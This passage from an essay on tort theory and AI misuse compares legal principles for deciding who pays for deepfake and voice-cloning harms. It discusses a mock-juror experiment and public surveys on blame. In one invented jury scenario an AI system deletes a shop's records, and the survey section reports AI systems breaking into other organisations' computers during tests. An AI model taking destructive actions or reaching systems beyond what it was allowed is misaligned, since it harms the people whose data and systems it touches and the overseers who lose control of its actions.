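An economist might reply that the $100 leaves out how a woman feels about disappearing from public view. If avoiding this were worth more than $50 to each woman, the filter would be the cheaper precaution. But the objection doesn't seem to depend on the exact sum. Judges and legal philosophers have proposed several principles that could explain the objection, and these lead to different answers about who should pay.

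### The wrongdoer should repair the wrong

Under corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, a person who wrongs another owes that person repair. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib defends a strict version, in which a court makes the defendant pay because he wronged the plaintiff, not to deter anyone or spread the loss. On this view, the man who made fake pictures of Molly Kelley owes her compensation even if she could have prevented them for a dollar. He would still not have met that obligation if a public fund gave her the same money.

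A hard case arises when the wrongdoer cannot be found and a company has made only a small mistake. Suppose a tired reviewer at a voice service approves a forged consent statement. If the service owed the victim a duty of care, it has wronged her too, but how much it owes her depends on luck, since the same lapse might cost it $50 or $500,000. If the reviewer did everything right, the victim has no claim under corrective justice against anyone she can find.

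### Whoever profits from a risk should carry its costs

The English case *Powell v Fall* (1880) supports holding a business liable even when it was careful. Sparks from a steam engine travelling by road set fire to a haystack, although nobody had run the engine carelessly. Lord Justice Bramwell held that the owner should pay. He reasoned that if the engine was profitable, the owner could pay out of the profits, and if it wasn't, it was doing the public more harm than good. The American law professor Keating (2003) similarly argues, in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, that it is unfair for a business to leave the cost of its blameless accidents on a few unlucky victims while other people enjoy the benefits.

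A developer differs from the engine's owner because the harm is done by a criminal who misuses its product. Still, if a model has millions of users, some misuse is about as predictable as sparks from a steam engine. The principle is harder to apply to a volunteer who trains an open-weight model at her own expense and gives it away, since she makes no profit, while start-ups that build on her work may make a lot.

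### People may impose only the risks they accept from others

George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) bases compensation on whether people expose one another to similar risks. Two pilots whose planes collide in mid-air have endangered each other about equally, so neither should pay unless he was careless. If a plane falls on a house, the pilot should pay even if he flew well, because the family inside posed no such danger to him. The usefulness of the flight doesn't matter. Fletcher would, however, excuse someone who could not have known of the risk.

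The women in the example have a strong claim under this principle, since posting a holiday photograph endangers nobody. Their claim does not weaken as AI becomes common, because most of the danger comes from the company that releases the model and the few people who misuse it. Nearly half of American adults had used an AI chatbot by June 2026, according to a survey that Nguyen and colleagues cite, but an honest question to a chatbot adds almost no danger. The risk therefore stays one-sided, unlike the ordinary risks that drivers accept from one another, since every driver adds some danger to the road.

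### Comparing what each person stands to lose

Keating objects to adding up small benefits to many people and weighing the total against a terrible loss to one. In his example, equipment has crushed a technician during a broadcast of *Baywatch* to a billion viewers, and saving her life would mean interrupting the programme for half an hour. If each viewer would pay one cent to avoid this, the interruption costs $10 million. A regulator who valued a life at $5 million and compared only the totals would let her die. Keating argues that no number of disappointed viewers can justify that. In his view, the number of people affected matters only when their losses are comparable, as when some people risk death and others paralysis.

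The Hand formula may therefore require too little care when a risk could kill people or do them severe, irreparable harm. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) describes two stricter standards in American law. The rules on pesticide residues in food require a safe level, whatever it costs to reach. The rules on hazardous air pollutants require companies to reduce the risk as far as is feasible, meaning as far as they can without destroying the activity.

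Suppose an image service earns $10 million a year before paying for safeguards. A filter costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm, so even the Hand formula requires it. Human review costs another $3 million and prevents only $2 million more. The formula doesn't require the review, but the feasibility standard does, because the service can afford it. Refusing to edit any picture of a real person would cost another $9 million and close the service. Only the safe-level standard could require that, and only if a significant risk remained. It is debatable whether a fake nude is the kind of harm that justifies these standards, because Keating mostly discusses physical injury.

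The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object that spending more on a precaution than it is worth can leave everyone worse off. If everyone faced the same risk, they might all prefer to keep the money. Keating replies that this treats society as one person weighing her own gains and losses, when one person dies and others save a little money. The objection is also weaker for sexual deepfakes, because women face much more of the risk than men.

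Calabresi's worry is harder to answer because there are lives at stake on both sides. He pointed out that money spent on rescuing identifiable people could often save more lives if spent on general safety measures.

Both sides can also suffer serious losses when a company restricts a chatbot. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that liability for suicides will push companies to give blunt responses or cut conversations off. Suicide isn't misuse, but a company afraid of lawsuits over shootings might likewise cut off a man who seeks help for violent thoughts.

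Keating would leave insignificant risks alone, since people could do little if they had to eliminate every tiny danger. But a one-in-a-million chance that a user will kill someone means about 100 deaths across 100 million users, so whether a risk seems insignificant can depend on whether a regulator looks at each user or at the whole service.

### What the principles imply for each party

Applied to AI misuse, the principles give roughly these answers.

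| | Wrongdoer repairs | Profit pays | Equal risks | Comparing stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable developer | Pays if it was careless | Pays even if it was careful | Pays if its model creates unusual danger | Must do more than the Hand formula requires if lives are at risk |
| Volunteer who releases an open-weight model | Pays if the release was careless | Pays little or nothing | Pays for unusual danger, unless she couldn't have known of it | May have to withhold a model that threatens lives |
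| Small deployer | Pays if it was careless | Pays, and closes if it can't | Pays if it creates unusual danger | Must take precautions its industry can afford, even if it can't |
| Honest user | Owes nothing | Can fairly pay a little more, because she benefits | Owes nothing if her use endangers nobody | Can fairly pay a little more, but shouldn't lose something vital for a minor gain to others |
| Victim who ignored a warning | Loses part of her award if that was careless | Keeps her claim | Keeps her claim if she endangered only herself | Depends on what heeding the warning would have cost her |

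The principles conflict most over the volunteer who gives her model away. Making her pay for all misuse seems harsh when other people get the benefits, but giving the model away doesn't make it any safer for strangers. Holding her liable only for a careless release is a reasonable compromise, though she could probably pay very little.

### When customers end up paying

When a court orders a company to pay damages, the company may pass the cost on to its customers, which can be fair. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, a California judge argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Suppose a voice-cloning service with 200,000 customers pays $5,000 to each of 100 scam victims a year. It can cover the $500,000 by charging each customer $2.50 a year. A narrator who clones her own voice has wronged nobody, but she benefits from the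 service, and losing $2.50 matters far less to her than losing $5,000 does to a victim.

The charge is harder to defend if it falls mainly on people with little money. If a transfer firm adds $3 to every payment to cover scams, someone sending $3,000 pays an extra 0.1 percent, while a migrant worker sending $60 home pays an extra 5 percent. A charge proportional to the payment would be fairer and would probably better match the possible loss.

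It is also objectionable for a company to save money on safeguards and then raise its prices to pay for the resulting harm, because its shareholders keep the savings while its customers pay the damages. Competition limits this, because customers can move to a more careful rival with lower prices, but they may have no alternative if one company dominates the market.

A company can spread a financial cost thinly across many people, but the harm from removing a feature may fall entirely on a few. If a voice service stops accepting old recordings, most customers will hardly notice, but a woman who has lost her speech to illness and has only old recordings of herself loses the chance to speak in her own voice again. Fairness to her may require an exception, such as accepting a doctor's letter, even if the exception costs the service more than it brings in.

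### How mock jurors divided the fault

Jurors may judge a victim who ignored a warning more harshly than some of these principles do. In their November 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of their 199 participants two of four invented accidents, in which the victim always lost $100,000:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice for his own enjoyment and shares the recordings. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
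- A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI system's warning to see a doctor. He follows its diet, adds a fast that his friend suggested, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- An AI system deletes a shop's records while clearing space on a server that the shop shares with a restaurant.

Once participants could no longer blame the AI, they assigned an average of 64 percent of the fault to the man who ignored the warning. He would recover no damages in a state that bars claims from victims with at least half the fault.

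At first, participants could divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent of them blamed the AI at least once. It received some fault in about 40 percent of answers about the novel, but only 16 percent of those about the kidnapping, where no evidence showed that the scammer had used the AI-made recording. The researchers then removed the AI as an option and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

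When first asked about the novel, three participants each assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Their second answers show why the estimate of how often blame moved to the victim or user ranges from 27 to 73 percent. The last two columns show how much the victim could collect if the user had no money.

| Second answer (victim / company / user) | Did blame move to the victim or user? | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
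|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | No | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | Only by the 73 percent measure | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | By both measures | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If the company should take on all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee, then blame moved to the victim or user in 71 of 97 answers (73 percent). If the AI's share should instead be divided among the other parties in proportion to their own shares, which would produce the answer in the middle row, then blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent). Choosing between the two figures therefore depends partly on whether it is fair to make a company answer for everything its AI does.

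The experiment had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts. All the participants had degrees, and they didn't discuss the cases with one another as a real jury would.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single injury by accident. The table shows how much this helps if the user can't pay. Joint and several liability doesn't help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it could be expensive for small companies.

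Jurors might invent a little fault to make a rich company pay for everything under joint and several liability. When Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about this rule and showed them the resulting payments, the estimated increase in answers that blamed the company was only 0.6 percentage points. The researchers conclude that jurors are unlikely to exploit the rule, but this may be too confident, because the true effect could plausibly be as large as 7.5 points.

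These findings carry over only partly to misuse. In the kidnapping case, participants could not assign blame to the scammer. If they could have, they would probably have given him most of it, because people tend to blame deliberate harm more than carelessness. Some jurors would still blame a victim for failing to check, but less blame might shift from the AI to her.

Joint and several liability would matter more because scammers can rarely pay, but it would be much harsher on a company with a small share of the fault. The proposal covers only unintentional acts, so it would not apply to scammers.

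### Who people think should pay

Surveys show strong support for holding AI companies responsible, although they mostly cover harms other than deliberate misuse. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, YouGov found that 56 percent of Britons held the company that built and deployed the AI most responsible, and 64 percent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) found that 56 percent of Canadians held AI companies primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people, while 12 percent chose parents and 9 percent chose the young people themselves.

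Experience with AI may soften these views. DOAR (2026), a litigation consultancy, surveyed 1,010 Americans eligible for jury service. Two-thirds thought companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. People who used AI regularly or knew more about it were less likely to agree.

People don't always hold the developer most responsible when a survey asks about each business separately. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* reports on a survey in 17 markets about inaccurate answers from chatbots. Fifty-four percent held the company using the chatbot most responsible for accuracy, and 26 percent its developer. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that only 12 percent ranked the platform as most responsible for harmful political content made by AI.

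The results also depend on whether the question is about preventing harm or paying for it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 Americans who should address the risks, and many named users and the public as well as companies and government. In an earlier study that Nguyen and colleagues describe, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. People may therefore accept that users or victims should take care without thinking they should pay for the harm.

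### Separating the precaution from the payment

Fairness and efficiency both support placing the cost on a voice service that relies on a tick-box when a better check would cost little. The service is careless, profits from the risk, and endangers strangers who pose no similar danger to it. It also risks somebody's savings to spare its customers a minute. The two principles conflict when an innocent person could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, or when everyone has taken due care and a victim still bears the loss.

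The conflict between efficiency and fairness is smaller if one party takes the precaution and another pays for it. The accountancy firm is often best placed to install a security update, but an AI developer could contribute to the $200 of staff time. If the developer pays a fixed sum for each completed update, the firm still has a reason to do the work. Keating accepts that efficient care is fair when money can fully repair the harm, because compensation can correct an unfair distribution afterwards.

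Some economists would leave this correction to the tax system. Keating explains in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that they think other laws should maximise wealth and taxes should redistribute it. But taxes mostly depend on what people earn or own, so while they can help poor people, they won't ordinarily return the $5,400 a scammer took from Deborah Del Mastro.

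Payment solves less of the problem for the women whose photographs are online. The image service could give each woman $100 to take her pictures down, which would cost it $500,000 less than the filter. None of the women would lose money, but they would all have to keep their pictures out of public view because of what strangers might do. The filter is fairer, and it would cost each user $1.50 a year if the service has a million users.
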